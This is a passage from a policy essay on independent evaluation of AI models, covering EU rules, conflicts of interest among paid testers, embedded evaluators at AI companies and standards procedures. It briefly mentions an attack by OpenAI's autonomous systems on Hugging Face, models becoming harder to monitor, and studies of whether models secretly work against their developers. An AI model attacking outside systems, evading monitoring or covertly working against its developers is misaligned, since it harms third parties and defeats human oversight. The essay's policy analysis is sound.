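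For now, the main guide is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission says it details how developers can meet their duties under the Act. A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security promises to write a framework for managing severe risks and to evaluate its models under it. As under the Illinois law, the developer defines the levels of risk it will accept.

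The Code goes further than Illinois on who does the testing. Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own staff. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, and when they searched early but could not find qualified evaluators. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

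Both exceptions could exempt many models. The developer makes the first judgement about whether its new model is as safe as the old one, and it may be wrong about abilities that an outside test would have revealed. Few organisations can test the most capable models, so a developer might also truthfully report that none was available. But the Code gives developers a reason to contact evaluators early, because a search that begins a week before release would be hard to defend.

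### What signing the Code proves

A developer that signs the Code only promises to follow it. Nobody certifies its models as safe when it signs, and it could still break the promise by releasing a model without the required evaluation. A company can also comply with the Act without signing if it shows the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

Following the Code is stronger evidence of compliance than signing it, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. The Commission calls the Code a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that only harmonised standards provide the presumption. Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that such codes have "limited legal effect" and removes the Commission's power to approve them through a formal implementing act. Developers may still rely on a code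 that has passed an official adequacy assessment.

If a dispute reached court, a developer that had followed the Code could cite the Code to show that it had met Article 55. The Commission could reply that the developer's evaluation was poor, without having to overturn a presumption that the developer had complied. In practice, the Commission would probably find it awkward to punish a developer for following recommendations that the Commission had endorsed.

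### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The duties on these models had already applied for a year. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

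The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with them. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office expects to use its formal powers where discussions are not enough.

In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The answers could show whether the companies' evaluations before release had missed something important.

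That month, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote an open letter to EU leaders urging the Commission to follow up with its full powers, including its own evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' evaluation results.

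## Can a tester paid by the developer be independent?

The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 wanted outsiders to check developers' results. But most outside testers need a developer's money, permission or both.

Three conflicts of interest can distort a test result. A developer that writes the test can leave out tasks its model fails. A developer that chooses and pays the tester can replace one who reports bad results. And a tester that sells the developer other services, or needs its permission to examine the next model, could lose that business or access by displeasing the developer. Fixing one conflict can leave the others in place. A company selling a model that recommends doses could use a nonprofit's questions and still hire the firm that grades the answers.

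A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that the companies building AI models also decide what counts as passing, whereas Boeing is not the only judge of whether its planes are ready to fly. Developers may also have a part in benchmarks published under an outside organisation's name. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score, and later conceded that it should have been more open. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders had to rely on the two organisations' word for this. Scale AI, which wrote DualChem, sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. A legislature would need to know about these ties before adopting either benchmark, although they do not show that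 the scores are wrong.

Testers paid by the developer can be more independent if they choose their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods to a model before release, though OpenAI still decides which teams to invite.

### How a competitor used the boiler code

ASME's boiler code requires automatically fired boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. In the 1960s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. A small rival, Hydrolevel, sold one with a time delay, so that a bobbing water level would not switch off the boiler needlessly. Early in 1971, Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

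John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for the Hartford boiler insurance company. They planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay complied, and McDonnell & Miller sent it in April 1971. ASME's staff passed the question to Hardin. He treated his answer as unofficial, which let him write it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee.

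Hardin answered that the device had to act as soon as the water reached the lowest visible point on the gauge, and that a delay left "no positive assurance" against a dangerous drop. He ignored the possibility of mounting a delayed device higher, where it would still cut off the fuel in time. An ASME employee signed the reply, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

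Hydrolevel found out in 1972 and complained. By then James chaired the subcommittee. He gave up the chair while his colleagues discussed the complaint, but he helped draft a critical sentence of ASME's second letter. That letter acknowledged that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. Hydrolevel sued in 1975 and later sold its assets for salvage value.

McDonnell & Miller's parent company and Hartford settled for a total of $800,000, while ASME went to trial. The jury set damages at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the settlements and tripled the remainder, as antitrust law allows, to reach $7.5 million. An appeals court upheld ASME's liability but ordered a new trial on the amount.

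In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court agreed, six to three, that ASME was liable. James and Hardin had acted with its apparent authority, which made the society responsible even though it had neither approved their scheme nor gained from it. At least 46 states had adopted the code, and the Court described ASME as "in reality an extra-governmental agency". It reasoned that a society facing damages would police its volunteers more carefully. ASME eventually paid $4.75 million to settle.

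ASME did not pay James or Hardin for their committee work, so a rule against paid testers would not have covered their conflict of interest. They also did not change the wording of the code. An AI company's engineer could do similar harm while serving on a committee that decides what counts as a "thorough" attempt to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, particularly if a rival used an unfamiliar method.

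### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies started charging the companies that issued the bonds. American law had already made a good rating valuable, because from 1936 federal rules stopped banks from buying bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using the ratings of approved agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold.

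Moody's began charging bond issuers before Standard & Poor's (S&P) did, which gave researchers an unusually clear comparison. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those that promised larger fees. This pattern is hard to explain unless payment influenced the ratings, though higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate.

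The consequences were much worse when the agencies rated bundles of home loans. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. Fees were partly to blame, but the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered every federal agency to find the rules that relied on credit ratings and replace the references with other measures of creditworthiness. This removed much of the ratings' legal force, but issuers could still pay for them. The Senate had voted 64–35 for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new structured security, such as a bundle of mortgages. The final Act required a study instead, and the SEC never set up the board.

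### The breast implants that passed eight inspections

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold breast implants to about 300,000 women worldwide, possibly more. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. Under EU law, a manufacturer of such devices chose and paid a private certifier, called a notified body, to approve its quality system. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

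TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland did not examine finished implants or the business records that could have shown PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15, 2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only when evidence suggested that a device might not comply. French appeal judges still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

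The weak procedure probably mattered more here than who paid the certifier. A certifier paid by the state would also have found nothing if it had called ahead and never opened an implant. But a certifier that wants to keep a customer has little reason to do more than the law requires, which was little at the time. EU rules now require an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

### The Gujarat pollution trial

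*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment comes much closer to showing how often paid testers are honest and what would have happened under another arrangement, which histories of scandals can't show.

Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers changed several things at once:

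- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The repeated measurements showed that auditors often reported false readings under the old system. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit.

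Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Firms that audited plants under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference can't come only from honest auditors ending up in one group. Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They presumably feared that the regulator would now learn the truth.

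Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody can say how much random assignment would have achieved without the pooled fees or the repeated measurements. A simple calculation suggests that the changes reinforce one another. Suppose a firm that grades the dose test would lose $1 million in future profit from a developer if it failed that developer's model. If the state repeats one test in five and catches every false result among them, the penalty must exceed $5 million to make lying unprofitable. If the state also assigns the testers, a false pass wins the firm no extra business, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

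A judgement about hidden misalignment is harder to check than a chimney reading or a dose test. The Gujarat engineers could put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading, and a second team could repeat the dose test.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model used inside the company can cause harm before release, and the danger also depends on how well staff monitor it. Apollo's example is an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, well before final testing.

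Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

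OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce the following month. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements on 16 November. The tasks and terms differ considerably among the four organizations.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can redact sensitive information |
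| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities, but only within this run and the agreed access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
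| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week project, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including those on internal models that the public won't see.

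Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said.

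Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the access was narrow and that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage an engineer from quietly reporting a problem. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

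Goodfire illustrates the conflict of interest that other services can create. Mowshowitz considers its role close to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence, but the prospect of a sale at that price would give most firms' owners a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer.

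### When the tester takes no money

METR has largely removed the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by developers. It is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. METR acknowledges that access remains a problem.

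Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, up until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced this design and made it slower to contest redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions. A tester hiding a serious conflict would be unlikely to publish these admissions, but they are also good evidence that the pressure Brundage and colleagues warned of is real.

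Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR shares a research centre with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where living with or dating someone at the client would normally disqualify an auditor.

METR's publications since then are evidence against the stronger version of this criticism. In its reviews, METR has openly questioned Anthropic's methods and its judgement about the warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably have avoided both subjects.

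The redactions are a more serious limitation. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's explanation, that the details could help other developers speed up their AI research, is plausible. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, and a court would find it hard to rely on such a report if the other side couldn't examine the evidence either.

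### Pay rules in Illinois, California and Gujarat

The new American laws address only some conflicts of interest. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result stops an auditor from earning a bonus for a favourable report. But an auditor on a fixed fee can still hope to be rehired next year, as the Gujarat auditors presumably did.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who checks the tester's work |
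|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody as a matter of routine |
| The Gujarat trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineers who repeat some of the measurements |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer, with a fee that cannot depend on the result | Nobody as a matter of routine |
| California's voluntary verifiers | The developer | Normally the developer | A state agency, which can suspend a verifier |
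| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | METR's donors | Readers, as far as redactions allow |

California comes closer to supervising the testers, but its agency doesn't assign verifiers to developers or repeat the verifiers' tests. Auditors in Illinois can demand the material they reasonably need, whereas METR has to ask for it. The Gujarat design also lacks this power.

The White House accord leaves even more open. It calls for independent assessments without defining independence or who is qualified to make them, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai wants testers to disclose their commercial relationships and submit to outside quality checks. Schellman, which Desai runs, sells AI assessments, so stricter qualifications might bring it business. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's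 *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would also protect careful firms from competitors who charge less for poor work.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes the most developed alternative to government testing. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could choose its own methods. The government would audit whether regulators achieve the outcomes and could set rules on how they compete. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would cover.

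They argue that agencies lack the technical ability to write good AI rules, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to settle questions of value. Under their proposal, a legislature might decide how much a hiring tool's results can differ between groups, and private regulators would compete to find the best way to measure and reduce the difference.

Companies would still choose their regulator, so they might favour the most lenient one. The model depends on the government noticing and withdrawing that regulator's licence. Officials could compare thousands of results each year for hiring tools or payment fraud, but catastrophes are too rare for this. If a strict regulator keeps the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and a lax one allows 2%, the strict one has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the lax one about 82%. After ten years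 without a disaster, the government would have very little evidence about which one to trust.

Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every problem. Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, concedes in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that only government can set minimum requirements that apply to everyone. Connecticut is trying a milder version of licensed verification, in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but wouldn't fully protect it.

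### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished, objects that licensed verifiers would usually depend on the developers who select and pay them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that accepted a flattering test would risk having to pay claims if the model later caused harm, while a verifier would keep its fee.

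Hartford's work on boilers supports this argument. LawAI adds that insurers can improve safety when their customers have too little reason to take care. For example, fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours. The homeowner gets no reward for protecting them, but a company that insures most of the street pays fewer claims.

Insurers have so far been reluctant to take on this role for AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models a customer uses or whether its controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify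 their customers' security. A law requiring AI companies to open their records to insurers might solve part of this problem.

Insurance works less well for losses far above the policy limit. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected loss is $500 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's share of that expected loss is only $1 million, so it has little financial reason to spend $20 million looking for the danger. Insurance therefore seems better suited to wrong doses and faulty software than to catastrophes, unless the law also makes somebody responsible for the losses above the limit.

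Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses one suggestion, making AI companies partly liable for one another's catastrophic failures. They might then insure each other through a jointly owned fund, as many large American law firms do, and would have reason to watch their competitors. Developers have the expertise to do this well, but they would also have the same opportunity McDonnell & Miller had to declare a smaller rival's design unsafe, so the fund would need outsiders to decide such disputes.

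### Random assignment, pooled fees and government testers

Random assignment would be simple for the dose test. A health ministry could approve ten laboratories, collect a standard fee from every seller and pick a laboratory at random for each model. For frontier models, there are far fewer testers to choose from. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the field of dedicated safety evaluation had a few hundred full-time employees, with roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. Specialists in biological weapons can't simply replace specialists in deceptive models. A draw might include only two or three qualified teams, and developers would soon know them all.

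Pooled funding does not need so many testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest levies on the industry, regulator-run funds, and payments by insurers or by business customers in sensitive sectors. They note that even a small levy could support a much larger supply of auditors. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of combined annual revenue, for example, would raise $100 million a year. They don't recommend any one model, because little evidence shows how well the alternatives work. Control of the money would matter, because if the developers' own trade association ran the fund, it could punish a critical tester just as a single customer could.

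Government testers do not have to please a customer, and a legislature can give them a right of access. The British AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is larger than any of the private groups. It already funds METR, which also earns a small part of its income from the European AI Office.

But governments have their own interests. They may want a domestic company to succeed, or prefer not to publicise a danger they have failed to deal with, as with the British government's unpublished fire test of 2001. Brundage and colleagues found that governments published little about their AI assessments, though the British institute was a partial exception. A public tester would need a duty to publish as well as a secure budget.

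### Scarce expertise and access

Developers can reply that completely separate testers would know too little. The developers' own engineers know how the models work, which tests have leaked and which tools bring out a model's full ability. A tester with no ties to any AI company might miss a danger that one of these engineers would spot quickly. Developers also have to protect information that rivals or criminals could use.

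This is a good argument for consulting developers, but a weaker one for letting them hire the tester or decide what it may publish. In Cheit's gas-heater case, industry supplied the test but a public agency made the final decision. An AI developer could likewise explain its systems, suggest tests and correct factual errors in a draft report. For example, METR sent companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* a week before publication as a courtesy, without asking for their approval.

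A law can free testers from relying on developers' goodwill for access more easily than for expertise. Illinois could keep its auditors' right of access but stop developers from hiring them. Its emergency management agency could choose each auditor from a list of qualified ones, pay the auditor from fees collected from all covered developers, and send a second team to repeat part of the work. Because there are so few evaluators, the second team might have to come from a government institute. A developer could still object to a particular auditor on security grounds or because it worked for a competitor, as long as somebody else decided whether the objection was justified.

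## What fair procedure should a test go through before it binds anyone?

Even a tester with no ties to the developer applies a test that somebody wrote. Governments adopt standards bodies' tests partly because those bodies follow rules about who may take part, see the draft, vote and complain. Most AI benchmarks have not gone through such a procedure.

### The American rules for consensus

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, accredits bodies that write technical standards, such as ASTM and ASME. It approves their documents as American National Standards if the bodies follow its procedural requirements, but doesn't write technical standards itself.

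Anyone a standard would directly and materially affect may take part in developing it. The standards body can't require voters to be members of the organization, and its fees must not be an undue barrier. It must also prevent any one interest from dominating. For a safety standard, this usually means that no single group, such as manufacturers, makes up more than a third of the voting committee. The body must announce the project and publish the draft for comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. It must answer objections in writing, with reasons, and show the unresolved ones to the committee, whose members can then change their votes. Typically, a majority of the committee must return a ballot, and two-thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions, must be in favor. Anyone affected can appeal on procedural grounds, first to the standards body and then to ANSI.

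Suppose a committee of 30 drafted the dose test. AI developers could hold at most ten seats. If everyone returned a ballot and six members who weren't developers abstained, the test would need 16 of the remaining 24 votes. The ten developers could not pass it alone, but they could block it by all voting against it.

OMB's Circular A-119 has similar criteria and defines consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". It doesn't set numerical limits on seats or votes.

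Neither document legally obliges a private group to follow these rules. ANSI's requirements are conditions of accreditation, which ANSI can withdraw from a body that breaks them. The Circular instructs federal agencies, so a group that ignores its criteria only loses the preference agencies give to consensus standards. A 2004 federal statute adds an incentive. A standards body that follows similar rules and notifies the antitrust authorities of its work can be liable only for actual damages in an antitrust case, instead of three times as much. The companies on its committees don't get this protection.

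### How steel companies filled a meeting

In 1980, Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit (tubing that protects electrical wires), asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to approve its product in the next National Electrical Code, which most states would adopt as law. One of the NFPA's expert panels supported the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

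Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies to plan a defence. Together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied recruited 155 of them, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on membership fees, registration and travel. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition.

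The meeting rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as planned, about 70% of the other votes supported plastic (390 to 164). Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to help because Allied had got around the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head sued under antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had subverted the consensus process, and it set damages at $3.8 million before tripling.

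Allied argued that influencing the code was a form of lobbying, because governments would adopt it. American antitrust law generally protects lobbying, even when a company wants the government to restrict its competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this defence 7–2. No government had given the association authority, and some of its voters had financial reasons to keep a competitor out. Allied was free to present evidence against plastic to the members, but not to fill the meeting with people who shared its commercial interest. The dissenting justices feared that the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from helping to write useful codes.

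Allied acted in the open and with real votes, unlike the two committee members in the Hydrolevel case. The meeting was open to anyone who paid, but it had no rule on balance among interests, so a company could buy influence by paying for more members. The NFPA now requires 180 days of membership before a person can vote. This makes last-minute recruitment harder, but a company that plans a year ahead can still recruit voters. A limit on the votes any one interest can hold would be a stronger protection.

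### Who sits on the EU's AI committee

A limit of this kind works only if someone records which interest each member represents. Outsiders can't check this for JTC 21, the European committee that drafts the AI Act's harmonised standards.

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They included representatives of consumer groups, trade unions, small businesses and organisations such as the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children online. Some of these groups have real influence over the drafting. The small-business group SBS leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. But only national standards bodies vote on the finished text, so a consumer group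 must persuade them to support its position.

EU law requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions to take part in standards work, and to report on how they do so. The EU also helps fund this participation, with average annual grants for standards work in all fields of about €1.4 million to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. CEN and CENELEC's duties are stronger than an American accreditation rule in one respect, because they are law, but they don't limit how many seats industry can hold.

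Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee. The campaigners wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions, so her inquiry examined how the Commission supervised the process rather than CEN and CENELEC themselves. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she stressed that the committee would have to make broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

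Citing a questionnaire from March 2025, the European Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But the results are on a platform that only authorised users can open, and the Commission didn't report how many members had answered. An "independent" expert may also have clients in industry. The Commission, which had seven officials registered as observers, conceded that the platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. A code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

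The Commission rejected the complainant's suggestion that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude engineers from AI companies, whose knowledge the committee needs. This is a sound reason not to ban these engineers, but it doesn't justify hiding who they are, because publishing affiliations would exclude nobody. The Commission also said that the effect of disclosure on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need study.

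In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, praised the Commission's cooperation but asked whether it had legal means to demand more openness. She closed the case on 25 November. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which it may decline to follow because the Ombudsman can't compel an institution to act.

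### Publishing a standard without the final vote

CEN and CENELEC normally consult the public on a draft (the enquiry), revise it, and then ask their national members to approve the final text in a formal vote. In October 2025, their technical boards adopted a shorter procedure for the late AI standards. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the enquiry. If the national members supported the draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and deal with the comments in the next edition.

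Suppose the dose test were one of these drafts, and Portugal's standards body noticed during the enquiry that it had no questions about newborns. Under the normal procedure, the committee could add some, and members could vote against the final text if it didn't. Under the shorter procedure, the test could be published without them, and hospitals might rely on it until the next edition.

CEN and CENELEC called the decision exceptional and temporary. They cited urgent demand for standards to support the AI Act, aimed to have them ready by the end of 2026, and argued that every national member and stakeholder could still comment during the enquiry. The Commission supported the change and promised to check each draft before its enquiry.

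Several of the committee's own members objected that the shortcut was likely to do serious harm to standardisation, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note on the dispute by the law firm CMS. Critics thought that a smaller drafting group and fewer stages would weaken consensus. Consensus matters more for the AI standards than for a technical specification that a company can safely ignore, because companies will use the standards to show that they have obeyed a law.

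The evidence since then favours the critics. Commission officials told the Copenhagen meeting that a shortage of technical expertise had caused much of the delay, and cancelling a vote doesn't fix that shortage. At the time, the risk-management working group was dealing with more than 400 requests for reconsideration, which suggests that its members did not yet agree. Two of the late drafts, on bias and data quality, had not reached public comment by July 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027, so the committee could now restore the formal vote for the unfinished standards without leaving companies unprepared when the rules take effect.

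### Can a benchmark borrow a standard's authority?

Governments accept consensus standards partly because many different interests have had a chance to object. Abdu and Jacobs criticize AI companies for claiming the same acceptance without that debate. They argue that calling an evaluation a standard makes it look less arbitrary than it is, because the label implies that the test is neutral and stable, that the people who wrote it are experts in what it measures, and that it works equally well for everyone.

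The second suggestion matters most for a binding test. The scoring rule determines what counts as bias, but an engineer who can measure how often a model gives a biased answer is not necessarily an expert on discrimination. Abdu and Jacobs want people who understand the harm, and people affected by the AI system, to help define what a test should measure. They also want society to agree on a standard before anyone writes an evaluation for it.

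Abdu and Jacobs see a further danger in waiting for better tests. In testimony to the US Senate, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with aircraft and cars, whose testing is far more developed, and called for funding to improve measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read the comparison as an argument for delaying regulation and leaving industry's technical experts at the centre of it. This reading is a little unfair to Amodei, because dangerous abilities are hard to measure. But if better measurement has to come before any law, the companies that know most about measurement can influence when a law is passed.

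Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private standards in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They concede that industry can capture a standards committee and that the process may lack democratic legitimacy. But they argue that critics should compare private standard-setting with real governments, which have their own weaknesses, rather than with an ideal regulator. The economist Harold Demsetz called comparison with an ideal the "nirvana" fallacy. Public consultation makes rules more accountable but slower, and detailed rules are clearer but go out of date sooner, so no institution can have every advantage. In their view, private standards adapt quickly, work across borders and draw on engineers who know the technology.

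The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Mueller and Yoo defend documents that many parties have agreed on through an open process, while Abdu and Jacobs mainly attack tests that had no such process. Neither paper gives much support to a benchmark written by one company. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose flaws OpenAI later exposed, shows how far a typical benchmark can be from meeting the consensus rules.

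| Consensus rule | How SWE-bench Verified came about |
|---|---|
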